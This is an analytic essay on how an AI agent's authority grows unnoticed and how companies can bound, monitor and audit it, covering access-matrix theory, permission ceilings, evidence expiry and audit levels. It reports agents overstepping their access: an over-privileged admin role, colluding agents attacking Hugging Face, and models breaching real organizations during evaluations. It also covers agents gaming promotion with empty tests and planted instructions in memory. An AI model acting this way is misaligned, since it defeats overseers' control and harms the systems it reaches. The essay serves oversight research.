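Growth in an agent's authority is hard to see when the agent already has many unused permissions, because one more would hardly stand out. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that needs two read-only tools to summarize the open issues in one repository. A common type of GitHub login gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, for every repository the user can access. They also cite one vendor's finding that the accounts it analyzed used only 1% of their permissions. At Anthropic, somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a cloud role with full administrative control, which auto mode blocked.

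An agent that delegates work can spread authority to other agents. Surapani and colleagues warn that a helper agent may have its own memory, instructions and login, each of which could let its authority drift from what the user delegated. Zhang and Zhang propose giving a helper only the authority that its parent has and its subtask needs. This prevents a single helper from exceeding its parent's authority, but it does not address what several helpers can do together. Franco and Gershenson (2026) conclude in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that agents that are provably safe alone can still behave unsafely as a group.

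Stored text can gain authority as an agent reuses it. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, trace how something an agent has merely observed can become evidence, then an instruction, then a standing procedure that controls a tool. They distinguish permission to store text from permission for that text to influence a later action. Suppose the coding agent saves a sentence from a support ticket saying that uploads to a certain address are approved. A gateway that compares addresses with a list will still block the upload. But if a model makes the decision and reads the agent's notes first, it may allow the upload because of that sentence.

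The best-measured way an agent's authority grows unnoticed is through people granting broad permissions for convenience. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. It found that 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can run shell commands itself. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode.

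Anthropic published these figures to argue for auto mode, so it had a reason to choose ones that make manual approval look bad. They still show that many users have let their agents do nearly everything their own logins allow. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules but leaves them in the settings file, and they apply again as soon as the user changes modes. An auditor therefore needs to know both the rules and the mode to tell what authority the agent has.

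### Can a right ever reach the agent?

Computer scientists formalized this question long before AI agents existed. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a system's permissions as a table called an access matrix. Each row is a subject, such as a person or a program, and each column is an object, such as a file. Each cell lists one subject's rights to one object. A subject can also be an object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects.

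Suppose the coding agent works alongside a release helper, a second agent that can write to the main branch.

| Subject | Project branch | Main branch | Release helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | own | own | own |
| Coding agent | write | none | none |
| Release helper | none | write | none |

One of the system's two commands lets the owner of a helper make another agent the helper's manager, and the other lets a manager acquire any right its helper has. The release helper sometimes hangs, so the developer considers making the coding agent its manager so that the agent can restart it.

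Harrison and colleagues explain how to test such a decision. The developer enters the new right in the table, then removes herself and anyone else she trusts not to misuse their rights. She does this because an owner can always give rights away, which would make the answer trivial. She then asks whether the remaining subjects could ever produce the unwanted right. Here they can in one step, because permission to restart a program also lets the coding agent acquire the helper's right to write to the main branch.

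In general, let $Q_0$ be the starting table and $r$ the right in question. The system is unsafe for $r$ if

$$\exists\, Q, \alpha:\quad Q_0 \vdash^{*} Q \ \text{ and }\ \alpha \text{ leaks } r \text{ from } Q$$

The symbol $\vdash^{*}$ means that some sequence of permitted commands, possibly empty, leads from the first table to the second. A command $\alpha$ leaks $r$ if it adds $r$ to a cell that did not contain it. In a small system with two commands, a person can determine by inspection whether $r$ can leak. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine this for every system.

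Their proof uses a permission system to simulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. A chain of subjects represents the tape, with each subject owning the next one. The rights each subject has to itself represent the symbol at that place on the tape and, where the machine is reading, the machine's current state. Each command carries out one move of the machine, and the system leaks a chosen right exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can tell for every Turing machine whether it will reach that state, so none can tell for every permission system whether a right will leak.

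In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found two errors in the 1976 paper, neither of which overturns this theorem. They also distinguish six versions of the question. A company usually wants to know whether a particular subject that starts without a particular right to a particular object can later gain that right. Tripunitara and Li show that this version is undecidable too.

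### What the theorem leaves possible

The result is about a method that would work for all systems, and Harrison and colleagues stress that it does not rule out a proof for a particular system or an algorithm for a whole class of them. They give such an algorithm for systems in which every command makes only one change, although they admit that these are "not terribly realistic". The question is also decidable for systems that cannot create new subjects or objects, but computer scientists know of no fast general method for answering it.

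Other restrictions make the question easy to answer. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* says that in the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in which the time to answer grows only in proportion to the system's size. Its subjects follow fixed rules to take rights from others, grant their own rights, create new objects and give up rights.

Recent work on AI agents shows the same pattern. Franco and Gershenson argue that no algorithm can predict whether an agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. The question becomes decidable when memory and running time are limited, but it remains impractically hard in general. *SoK* (2025), a review of authorization for agents, concludes that nobody can quantify an agent's risk in advance. That conclusion does not follow, because a company without an exact method for every possible input may still be able to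 estimate failure rates on its own tasks or prove an upper limit on what the agent can do.

A vendor can therefore support the claim that authority "cannot" grow only for a system with stated restrictions. The theorem rules out a general scanner that always gives a correct answer for any configuration of any agent. A vendor could instead show that only one command adds rights to the coding agent's row, and that only a manager can run it. The question is then easy to settle, because no sequence of the agent's own commands can add rights to that row.

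Preventing growth in an agent's authority is also easier than predicting it. The rule that the coding agent never acquires the right to write to the main branch is a safety property in Schneider's sense, and a reference monitor can refuse the step that would grant that right, even if no one could have foreseen it.

### A ceiling that good conduct cannot raise

Zhang and Zhang build on this idea. They want an agent's authority to change with its work, because a fixed set of permissions is either too small for many tasks or too large for most of them. Their design limits the changes as follows.

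1. When the company grants authority, it fixes a ceiling $B$, a starting authority $P_0$ inside the ceiling, and a list of the kinds of change to the agent or its task that the grant can survive.
2. During the work, the system proposes a new authority $P_t^{\text{prop}}$. Reductions take effect without conditions.
3. Any other change needs evidence of a kind that the grant specifies, such as passed tests or a low error rate.
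4. The monitor keeps only the part of the proposal that lies inside the ceiling:

$$P_t = P_t^{\text{prop}} \cap B$$

5. Before each action, the monitor checks that every effect the action requests lies inside $P_t$.

Only the person who issues grants can replace the ceiling. If $\mathrm{Req}(a)$ is the set of effects that action $a$ requests, and $\mathrm{Eff}(a)$ is the set it actually has, then

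$$\mathrm{Eff}(a) \subseteq \mathrm{Req}(a) \subseteq P_t \subseteq B$$

The first inclusion holds only if an action never does more than its request shows. The check before the action ensures the second, and the intersection with the ceiling ensures the third. None of the three inclusions depends on the evidence of good conduct, so if that evidence is false, $P_t$ may be larger than it should be, but it still cannot extend beyond $B$.

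Suppose the coding agent's ceiling allows it to edit its project branch, run tests and restart the test server. At first it may only edit the branch and run tests. After 50 changes that pass their tests, the system proposes to let it restart the server and write to the main branch. The monitor allows the restarts, which are within the ceiling, but refuses write access to the main branch, which is outside it. If the agent passed by writing empty tests that always pass, it has gained the right to restart the server without earning it, but it still cannot write to the main branch.

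This division lets a company rely on weak evidence where it can tolerate a mistake. Passing tests is some evidence that the agent can restart a server competently, but little evidence that it would resist a planted instruction. This is one reason Zhang and Zhang don't let test results move the ceiling.

Authority also tends to stay high after an agent has earned it. Zhang and Zhang suggest removing any permission that goes unused for a set number of steps. In the design by Parkinson and colleagues, extra authority is a temporary lease that uses up part of a limited budget, and authority returns to a small baseline when the lease expires. Both measures reduce how much authority is active during normal operation. But removing unused permissions does not by itself lower the guaranteed limit, because an agent that earned a permission once can earn it again in the same way.

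### When conduct can raise the ceiling

Many companies and industry groups recommend expanding an agent's autonomy as it proves reliable. Suppose the coding agent may write to the main branch after 100 clean changes and edit its own permission file after 1,000. A manager who looks at the agent after its twentieth change may think it is confined to its project branch. Zhang and Zhang show that if the agent can produce the evidence for every promotion itself, the only guaranteed limits are those of the highest stage. In this example, an agent at the highest stage can edit the permission file, which determines all the other limits.

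The company has lost a limit that an auditor could check without judging the agent's conduct. The auditor must now find out whether each of the 1,000 changes was clean, whether the agent could influence the tests, and whether its behavior on small changes predicts its behavior with the permission file. The first two questions are about the record, but the third is about conditions the agent has never faced. An agent could also reach the last stage honestly and then follow a planted instruction the next day.

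Supporters of gradual autonomy can reply that people earn trust in this way. A manager who reviews an employee's record and then decides to promote them is making a new grant of authority, which a fixed ceiling allows. The problem arises when promotion happens automatically once a counter reaches a set number. Zhang and Zhang accept that a promotion rule can keep an agent below the top stage if it depends on something the agent cannot bring about, such as a person's signature or an evaluation that an independent team controls. In the example, requiring a manager's signature at 100 changes would keep the agent from reaching the main branch until she signed.

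The fixed ceiling does not prevent the manager from raising it. If she does so whenever a prompt interrupts her, every expansion is formally a new grant, so the theorem still holds but the ceiling limits little. Anthropic's figures suggest that many users would do this. A company should therefore set the ceiling where individual developers cannot raise it, just as central administrators can set denials in Claude Code that developers cannot override.

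### What the ceiling does not cover

Zhang and Zhang prove a limit on separate effects, but it does not cover information that passes between them. The coding agent could stay within its ceiling while a public build report revealed a confidential plan it had read. Parkinson and colleagues address this with a ceiling on combinations. In their example, no session may combine all three of untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel that sends information out or changes something outside. Returning a permission does not erase what the agent has read, so their system records which of the three a session has had until somebody discards the session's context.

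The first inclusion in the chain can also fail. Zhang and Zhang describe a test tool that starts sending its results to an outside service after an update. The monitor has no record of the update, so it still treats each request as a local test and allows it. It applies its rule correctly to an outdated description of the tool, and the number of forbidden effects can grow without limit. Zhang and Zhang therefore recommend first measuring whether a product's monitor is notified of such changes. They have not yet measured how often authority drifts in deployed systems, and they offer no general method for deciding how high a ceiling should be.

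### How long growth goes unnoticed

A useful measure of how long an agent's expanded authority goes unnoticed is the detection delay, the time from when the agent first has or uses authority nobody granted to when a responsible person learns of it. The delay is longer for the people whose systems the agent reached if the developer does not tell them at once.

Three sets of incidents from 2026 show how much these delays vary.

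| Incident | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When those affected learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Medicare portal | June | August | September |
| Attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | July 11–13 | July 20 | By July 16, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| Breaches of three organizations in Anthropic's evaluations | From April | By July 30 | Public disclosure on July 30 |

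OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The attack had ended about a week earlier, and Hugging Face had already announced it. According to METR's investigation, about 1,200 agents were supposed to work separately, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. An inventory that listed each agent's permissions separately would have missed what the agents could do as a group.

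Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's incidents occurred during misconfigured security evaluations. The company had assumed that the evaluations could affect only practice targets, but its models breached three real organizations. Anthropic disclosed the incidents publicly three to four months after the earliest ones. It may have learned of them before then, so this period is an upper limit on its detection delay.

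In the Medicare case, the developer took roughly two months to learn of the incident, and those affected learned about a month after that. The developer therefore cannot be assumed to notice promptly what its agents have done on someone else's system. By contrast, when an OpenAI model reached the live internet during training in September, monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes. The cases are too few and too different to show a trend, but they show that fast detection in one part of a company's operations does not guarantee fast detection elsewhere.

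The table probably understates typical delays because it contains only incidents that somebody discovered. An expansion that began in April and is still undiscovered has no end date, so it cannot appear in the table.

### What would support the claim

A company could start with an inventory of the agent's effective permissions, made by someone other than the team that runs the agent. The inventory should draw on the records of the services that grant access, such as the code server and the cloud provider, because the agent's own permission file lists only what its program will allow. If the agent can run shell commands, nobody can compute its effective authority exactly. The inventory therefore has to overestimate it, as Zhang and Zhang recommend, even though this produces false alarms.

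Reviewers should compare each new inventory with the authority that managers approved, not only with the previous inventory. Suppose an unapproved line appears in the coding agent's permission file on Monday and the reviewer overlooks it. Comparing Tuesday's file with Monday's shows no change, but comparing it with the approved list shows the line every night until somebody removes or approves it. Tripunitara and Li found a similar ambiguity in Harrison and colleagues' 1976 definition of a leak, in which a right appears where it did not exist "before". "Before" could mean at the previous moment or at the start, and Tripunitara and Li argue that Harrison and colleagues most likely meant the start.

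Repeated comparison with the approved list also gives reviewers more than one chance. If they compare the lists every $T$ days and notice a given expansion with probability $q$ each time, and expansions begin at random times, the average detection delay is

$$T\left(\frac{1}{q} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

A nightly review that detects half of the expansions has an average delay of 1.5 days, compared with almost 17 days for a monthly review that detects 95%. The formula assumes that each review's chance of detecting an expansion is independent of the other reviews. If the inventory omits helper agents, $q$ is zero for an expansion through a helper, and more frequent reviews will never detect it.

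Periodic inventories also miss rights that are granted and removed between one inventory and the next. Harrison and colleagues count a command as leaking a right even if the same command deletes the right at the end, because data could pass while the right exists. A company should therefore log every grant and removal and protect the log from later editing.

The company can test its review process by planting harmless expansions of an agent's authority without telling the reviewers, then measuring how long they take to find each one. The tests should cover every way an agent's authority can grow.

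| Route | What the inventory needs to include | A possible planted expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Combined steps | The rights of every login that runs files the agent can edit | A build setting that opens a connection to a test address the company owns |
| New tools and settings | Every tool, its version and the rights of its login | Permission to write to an empty test repository |
| Delegation | Every helper agent and its login | A helper with one right that its parent lacks |
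| Remembered text | Notes that later sessions load as instructions | A note that declares a harmless but unapproved action approved |
| Standing permissions | The rules and the current mode on every machine | A rule on a test laptop that allows any Python program |

Suppose the company plants 60 expansions, 12 for each route, and reviewers find all of them within a day. If the trials are independent and resemble real expansions, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that reviewers would miss no more than about 5% of such a mixture within a day. For any single route, 12 successes only lower the upper bound on the miss rate to about 22%. A company that worries most about delegation should plant more expansions through that route.

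The report of the trials should include the expansions that nobody found. Suppose that in a smaller trial reviewers find 17 of 20 expansions after one day and two more after ten days, but still have not found the last when the trial ends on day 60. The average for the 19 they found is about two days, but it leaves out the expansion that went unnoticed for all 60 days. If that expansion had been real, the agent could have used the extra authority throughout.

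## How long does evidence last when the system changes?

A trial of planted expansions tests the agent, inventory and reviewers a company has on the day of the trial. Most other evidence for an enforcement claim also describes the system on a particular date, but developers often upgrade the model, rewrite the prompt and connect new tools. After each change, somebody has to decide which earlier results still count, and people disagree about what the agent should be allowed to do until then.

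### Approval by version or standing approval

Some people treat approval as applying only to the version that evaluators tested. In their view, if the model, its instructions or its tools change, the approval lapses until somebody repeats the relevant tests. Code-hosting services offer a similar rule for code review, where a project can automatically cancel a reviewer's approval if the author later changes the code.

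The main reason to retest after every change is that nobody can predict a change's effect from its description. The move from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 raised the violation rate on ODCV-Bench from 6.3% to 21.2%, and a company would rather discover such an increase in a test than from a customer. The main drawback is delay, and no company will repeat a full outside review after every prompt edit. A company that must retest everything may keep running a version with a known security flaw while it waits, or call a change too small to count. An agent that saves notes after every session also has no fixed version to approve.

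Others treat approval as permission that lasts as long as monitoring supports it. Under the principle of runtime assurance, an agent must keep the properties that people checked before approving it, whatever it has since stored or encountered. Monitors that don't rely on the agent's own reports look for drift, and operators keep copies of its memory so they can restore an earlier state. This approach can catch unannounced changes that a rule about versions would miss. But the agent still has full authority when it first acts after a change, and monitoring may detect a violation only after the damage is done, or may never detect slow drift.

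People who approve each version also monitor, and people who favor standing approval also test before the first release. They disagree about the period after a change, when nobody yet has evidence about the new system. Under approval by version, the agent loses its authority until there is evidence, while under standing approval it keeps its authority until somebody finds a problem.

### What each change does to earlier evidence

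If the company upgrades the coding agent's model but leaves the gateway alone, the gateway still checks each destination against the same list of 12 addresses, so the code review and the 3,000 blocked uploads are as informative as before. The agent's violation rate in tests, its resistance to planted instructions and its months without incident were all observed with the old model. At best, they give the company some reason to expect similar conduct from a close successor.

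Some evidence about the gateway also becomes weaker. The outside team's failed attack supports the claim that the agent can't alter the gateway only if the agent is no better at attacking the gateway than the team was, and a more capable model might be better. If the check were itself a model, as in Claude Code's auto mode, replacing that model would also make the check's measured error rates out of date.

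Other changes affect different parts of the evidence.

| What changes | Earlier evidence that still applies | Evidence the company needs to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests of what the gateway blocks | Tests and records of the agent's conduct; attacks on the gateway |
| Instructions | Tests of what the gateway blocks | Tests of whether the agent follows its rules |
| Tools | Tests of the gateway, for requests that reach it | Proof that every request reaches it; the inventory of permissions |
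| Memory | Tests of the gateway; behavior in sessions that load no notes | Behavior in sessions that load the new notes |
| Users | Error rates for each type of task | The mix of tasks, and so the overall violation rate |
| Surroundings | Tests whose conditions still hold | Claims about the network, the permitted addresses and likely attackers |

A new instruction may not change a system's behavior. GPT-5.5, for example, behaved the same with and without a taught rule. But only a test can establish that an instruction has made no difference.

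When a system's tools change, how long evidence about a check lasts depends largely on how the check works. In *Governable Individuals*, Qin and colleagues report a test of several monitors against 32 attacks that disguised a forbidden effect. A monitor that judged actions by name let through 75% of them, while one that traced what each action touched let through none. Evidence about a check that relies on names is likely to expire sooner, because a tool can keep its name while its effects change.

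Changes in the agent's surroundings are the easiest to overlook because the agent's version stays the same. In June, another team gave the build servers a direct connection, which undermined the safety case even though neither the agent nor the gateway had changed.

### Authority that shrinks when evidence lapses

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes making an agent's authority depend on the evidence, and it distinguishes valid evidence from applicable evidence. Evidence is valid if it is authentic and has not expired, and applicable if the conditions in which it was obtained still hold. After a model upgrade, a test of the old model remains a valid record, but it no longer applies to the agent in use.

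Let $E_t$ be all the evidence available at time $t$, and $X_t$ the current state of the agent and its surroundings. The evidence that counts is

$$E_t^* = \{\, e \in E_t : \mathrm{Valid}(e,t) \ \wedge\ \mathrm{Applicable}(e, X_t) \,\}$$

This evidence supports a set of claims $C_t$, such as "the agent resists planted instructions". A policy $P$, which people write, determines how much authority those claims justify. With $B$ for the fixed ceiling, the authority in force is

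$$A_t = F(B, X_t, E_t^*, C_t, P), \qquad A_t \preceq B$$

where $\preceq$ means "permits no more than". The system recomputes $A_t$ when something changes that the evidence, the policy or the ceiling depends on. After the upgrade, the coding agent might keep its right to edit the project branch, because people review that work anyway, but need approval to restart the test server. Once the new model passes the tests, it could regain that right. In Zhang and Zhang's design, by contrast, a change that goes too far suspends the whole grant.

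Each change in authority also advances a counter. An action approved under an earlier count needs new approval, so an upload waiting in a queue can't go ahead on a permission that has since lapsed.

Shajari tested the design on a trading agent connected to a simulated broker. In one test, the agent stayed the same but the market moved outside the conditions covered by the earlier evaluation. The limit on an order fell from $10,000 to $1,000, and the agent could only propose practice orders for a person to approve. The agent regained its authority when the market returned to normal. Replacing the model also reduced the agent's authority, while changing a dashboard's color theme had no effect. An order approved before a reduction and submitted afterwards never reached the broker.

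Another test applied two policies to the same evidence and the same change. The cautious policy ended live trading, and the tolerant one allowed live orders of up to $5,000. The agent's authority therefore depends on the policy as well as the evidence, and a company could adopt this design and still choose a policy under which the agent loses very little authority when evidence lapses.

These scripted tests show that the software follows its design in the cases tried. Several parts of the design exist only as an untested model: expanding authority in stages as evidence accumulates, reducing it when monitors detect worse behavior, controlling delegation to other agents, and handling agents that learn during use. The tests also went only as far as a local gateway, so they don't show that an outside broker would refuse an outdated order.

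The design's largest weakness is that it responds only to changes that somebody observes and has listed as relevant. Shajari acknowledges that an unobserved change leaves the old authority in force. If nobody had reported the June connection to the system, the coding agent would have kept all its permissions.

### Approvals tied to exact versions

Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, proposes "runtime assurance contracts", which are closer to approval by version. A contract lists conditions, called gates, that must all hold before an agent takes a consequential action. When a person approves an action, the system records the versions of the context, rules, software component, input and output that the person reviewed. The approval lapses if any of them changes before the agent acts.

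Suppose a manager approves a release on Monday and the company upgrades the model on Tuesday. If the contract lists the model as a component, the agent has to ask for approval again. Shajari's design would first check whether any of the justification for the release depended on the model. The contract is easier to audit and doesn't require a complete map of dependencies, but it will interrupt work more often for changes that don't matter.

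A gate with an unknown result blocks the action just as a failed gate does. This is important after an update, because a test that nobody has repeated has no current result. Under a scoring rule, good results elsewhere could outweigh the gap. Such a rule allows an action if

$$\sum_i w_i m_i < \tau$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if warning sign $i$ is present and 0 if it is not, $w_i$ is its weight, and $\tau$ is the limit. In one vendor's published example, the weights are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and the limit is 0.6, so no single warning sign can stop an action. Zabolotnii proves that, if each sign sometimes appears alone, the scoring rule makes the same decisions as the gates exactly when the limit is no higher than the smallest weight, here 0.25. A company can therefore use a score safely in this respect, provided it sets the limit so low that any one warning is enough.

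The evidence for these contracts is entirely synthetic. The full contract gave the intended result on all 18 hand-written sequences of events. A version that kept accepting checks and approvals after the context or policy had changed gave the intended result on 13. The difference illustrates what expiry adds, but Zabolotnii chose the sequences. In a later set of 24 episodes, the contract did no better than a separate program with the same features.

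Gates also can't respond to violations they don't detect. OpenAI's Codex wrote 79 violations without access to the gates, and 35 got through. Excluding cases that the detectors weren't meant to catch or that resulted from the test setup, the gates still missed 16 of 62. Zabolotnii also warns that blocking by default can itself cause harm, for instance by delaying medical care, but has not measured that harm in real use.

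### Two models with identical answers

Both designs depend on the company knowing that something has changed. A company that rents its model from a provider can't inspect the model, and the provider may replace it without changing its name. One precaution is to ask the model the same questions every week and investigate if the answers change.

Qin and colleagues tried this kind of check on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which come from different providers. The two models gave identical answers to all 24 questions in a set about governance decisions, and both got the top score. Those answers would not have shown whether a supplier had swapped one model for the other.

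Harder questions might well have revealed differences between these two models. Even if the 24 questions had been a random sample from a much larger pool, and the models had answered them identically, the models could still, at 95% confidence, disagree on up to about 12% of the pool. Any fixed set of questions can show only that two models behave alike on those questions. Supporters of standing approval can rightly reply that a swap does no harm where the agent's conduct stays the same, but the company also relies on the agent in situations the questions don't cover.

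The company therefore also needs a signed record of the configuration. For the coding agent, this record could list the model's name and version, the instructions, the tools and the permission file. A responsible person signs a hash of the list, and a nightly program recomputes the hash from what is installed. If a developer has changed one line of the instructions, the hashes differ, even if the agent would answer every test question as before. The company can then compare the signed list with the installed configuration to see what changed and which tests to repeat.

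Qin and colleagues consider robots that learn as they work, for which a hash of the model would be out of date after the first update. They therefore leave the model's weights out of the signed commitment and include the robot's purpose, prohibitions, authority and permitted capabilities. The robot can keep learning without a new signature, but it needs one if its authority is widened or its model supplier changes.

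Signatures can't prove which model a provider is running, because the company can sign only the name the provider gives it. Proof would need cryptographic or hardware evidence from the provider, which Qin and colleagues regard as an open problem. Until then, the weekly questions are still worth asking because they may expose an undeclared swap that the record can't. Both checks will miss a swap that changes neither the declared name nor the answers.

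### How often do results reverse?

Much of the disagreement is over how often an update reverses an earlier result, which nobody has measured well. If each update independently has probability $r$ of reversing a result, the chance that the result goes $k$ updates without a reversal is $(1-r)^k$. With $r$ at 1%, a result has about a 90% chance of surviving ten updates, and standing approval looks reasonable for mistakes that people can undo. With $r$ at 20%, the chance is about 11%, and relying on the old result would be reckless.

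The ODCV-Bench comparisons offer early evidence that a large update can change whether a model passes. If a company accepted any model with a violation rate below 10%, GPT-5.1 would have passed but GPT-5.5 would have failed. The verdict would have stayed the same between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, and between Gemini Pro 3.0 and 3.1. The comparisons include only a few pairs of models on one benchmark, and they don't cover edited prompts, added tools or minor releases.

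Companies could collect the missing data by running the same tests after every update, even those that seem trivial. The signed configuration records would show how large each update was, for example how many lines of instructions changed or how many tools the developers added. Companies should also repeat the tests when nothing has changed, because a system with a true violation rate of 9% will sometimes score 11% by chance. If 60 small prompt edits produced no reversals, the 3/n rule would put $r$ for such edits below about 5%.

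Whether to retest after a change depends on what the agent is allowed to do, as well as on $r$, the chance that the change reverses the earlier result. Retesting before use is worthwhile if $r \times L$ is greater than the cost of the test, where $L$ is the loss the company would suffer before monitoring caught the problem. Suppose a prompt edit has a 2% chance of reversing a result, and a test costs $500. If the worst outcome is $1,000 of wasted work on a project branch, the expected loss is $20, and the test isn't worth running. If the same agent can make payments and could lose $1 million before anyone noticed, the expected loss is $20,000, and the test is worth running.

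## Whose evidence should count?

The company decides whether a $500 retest is worth running, based on its own estimates of the chance of a reversal and the size of the loss. If it's in a hurry, it can lower either estimate until the test no longer seems worthwhile. It usually also writes the test cases, keeps the logs and hires the attackers. People disagree about whether customers and regulators should accept evidence from the party that makes the claim, and about how much an outsider has to see to produce better evidence.

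### The case for each side

Insiders know where to look. The engineer who gave the build servers a direct connection in June could report it in one sentence, while an outsider might search for weeks. Insiders can also handle details that would help an attacker or a competitor. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members build the most capable models. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) argues that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but do not replace it. It adds that few outside organizations can do these assessments securely and that, without technical standards, their results are hard to compare. OpenAI likewise describes independent evaluations as a supplement to its own.

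The Forum lists three ways outsiders can help. They can confirm the developer's work by repeating or reviewing it, test the same claim with their own methods, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. For the coding agent, they might rerun the 3,000 uploads, search for another way out of the network, or help the company's engineers write more test cases. Helping to write test cases adds labor but no independent check, so a customer who reads that "third parties assessed the product" should ask what those parties did.

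*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that a company cannot earn outsiders' trust by checking its own work. Members of a close team tend to share assumptions and suppress doubts, and a company that profits from a release has a reason to narrow the safety review. The paper still supports internal testing, so it disagrees with the Forum mostly about whether such testing is enough to justify a claim to outsiders.

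Both groups have interests at stake. The Forum's members are the companies that auditors would examine, and several of the 48 authors work for organizations that assess AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. To support their side, Brundage and colleagues cite problems that British and American government testers found and developers fixed before release. These cases show that outsiders find real problems, but not that they find more than a second internal team would have in the same time.

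### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. They wrote the levels for companies that train frontier models, not companies that only use an agent, but the reasoning also applies to the coding agent.

At AAL-1, the auditor tests the system through a remote interface, with its safety filters on and off, and reads a limited set of internal documents. The auditor largely accepts the company's statements without verifying them. An audit at this level can expose basic failures and obvious gaps between policies and documentation, but not intentional concealment. For the coding agent, an AAL-1 auditor would try some uploads, read the March network diagram and accept it as accurate.

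At AAL-2, the auditor also gets samples of internal logs, records of past incidents and decisions, complete safety cases and interviews with staff. The auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the audited model is the one in use. This can reveal sloppy practice and selective reporting of good results. The auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone.

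That assumption matters a great deal. Suppose the company has 40 build servers and only four of them got the direct connection in June. If the auditor inspects $n$ servers at random, the chance of finding at least one of the four is

$$1 - \binom{40-n}{4} \Big/ \binom{40}{4}$$

The chance is about 43% with five servers and 70% with ten. If the company picks the servers, it can make the chance zero.

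At AAL-3, the auditor can examine any system, process or decision over several years, with full access to the models and continuous monitoring. Someone other than the audited company must fund the audit. The audit depends on working monitoring equipment and at least one honest, competent auditor. It would expose most concealment, but might miss collusion among several parties or corruption of the monitoring itself. For the coding agent, an automatic record of every server's connections would alert the auditor in June.

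At AAL-4, auditors assume the company may be trying hard to cheat. Several separately chosen teams would inspect the hardware at short notice, use logs that expose tampering, and look for build servers the company had never declared. Brundage and colleagues think this could reveal even fairly small hidden training runs, though not an entirely new method of evasion. They envision uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

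| Level | Length | Rough cost | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Feasible, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Not yet; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Not yet; possibly late 2027 |

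The paper states that its cost estimates are guesses. When it was published, nobody could yet carry out the levels that could rule out serious deception.

### Two other ways to grade a claim

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, has seven evaluation assurance levels, from basic functional testing at level 1 to a formally verified design at level 7. The levels measure how thoroughly a laboratory examined a product, not how strong its protections are, although higher levels require the laboratory to try attacks that take more skill. The vendor lists the security functions and the conditions of use, and the grade applies only to those. Microsoft's Windows 2000 reached level 4 in 2002 against requirements written for a well-managed group of users who were not hostile, so the certificate gave buyers little assurance about determined attackers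 on the internet.

*AI Governance Verified* (Hillier, 2026) grades how an organization governs its AI. J. D. Hillier, who works for the company Certisyn, published it as an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. The draft is not an adopted standard and expires on February 13, 2027. According to its notice, readers should cite it only as "work in progress".

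The draft has three levels. "Documented" requires written policies, an inventory of AI systems and a responsible owner, with at least three months of evidence. "Operational" requires six months of evidence that people use the controls, review them and handle exceptions. "Adversarial-ready" requires twelve months and evidence that the controls withstand attacks, although the draft calls for adversarial testing only "where in scope". An organization gets a level in each of eight areas, such as access control and logging, and its overall level is normally the lowest of the eight. The draft requires the same claims and evidence to produce the same result, but it leaves out the scoring method, so an outsider couldn't recompute a result from the document alone.

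The coding agent's company could get a respectable grade under each scheme without anyone noticing the June connection.

| Scheme | What it would grade | A plausible grade | Why the June connection could escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assurance Levels | The agent, and the practices around it | AAL-1 | The auditor accepts the network diagram |
| Common Criteria | The gateway | Level 4 | The vendor lists "all traffic passes through the gateway" as an assumption about the customer's network |
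| Hillier's draft | The company's controls and records | Operational | The evidence comes from the gateway's log, which has no entry for traffic that bypasses it |

A stricter audit could find the connection, for instance by comparing the gateway's log with a record from the servers. But a customer can't tell from the grade alone whether anyone made that comparison. OpenAI says the most useful evaluation reports state which claim the test was meant to examine, and the same advice applies to certificates.

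### Legal duties and promises in December 2026

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to evaluate these models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the models.

The Act's logging rules, which do not apply yet, cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but not ordinary coding agents. High-risk systems will have to record events automatically, and both providers and the organizations that use the systems will have to keep the logs for at least six months. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. The later date is for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.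 For most high-risk uses, the provider may assess its own compliance.

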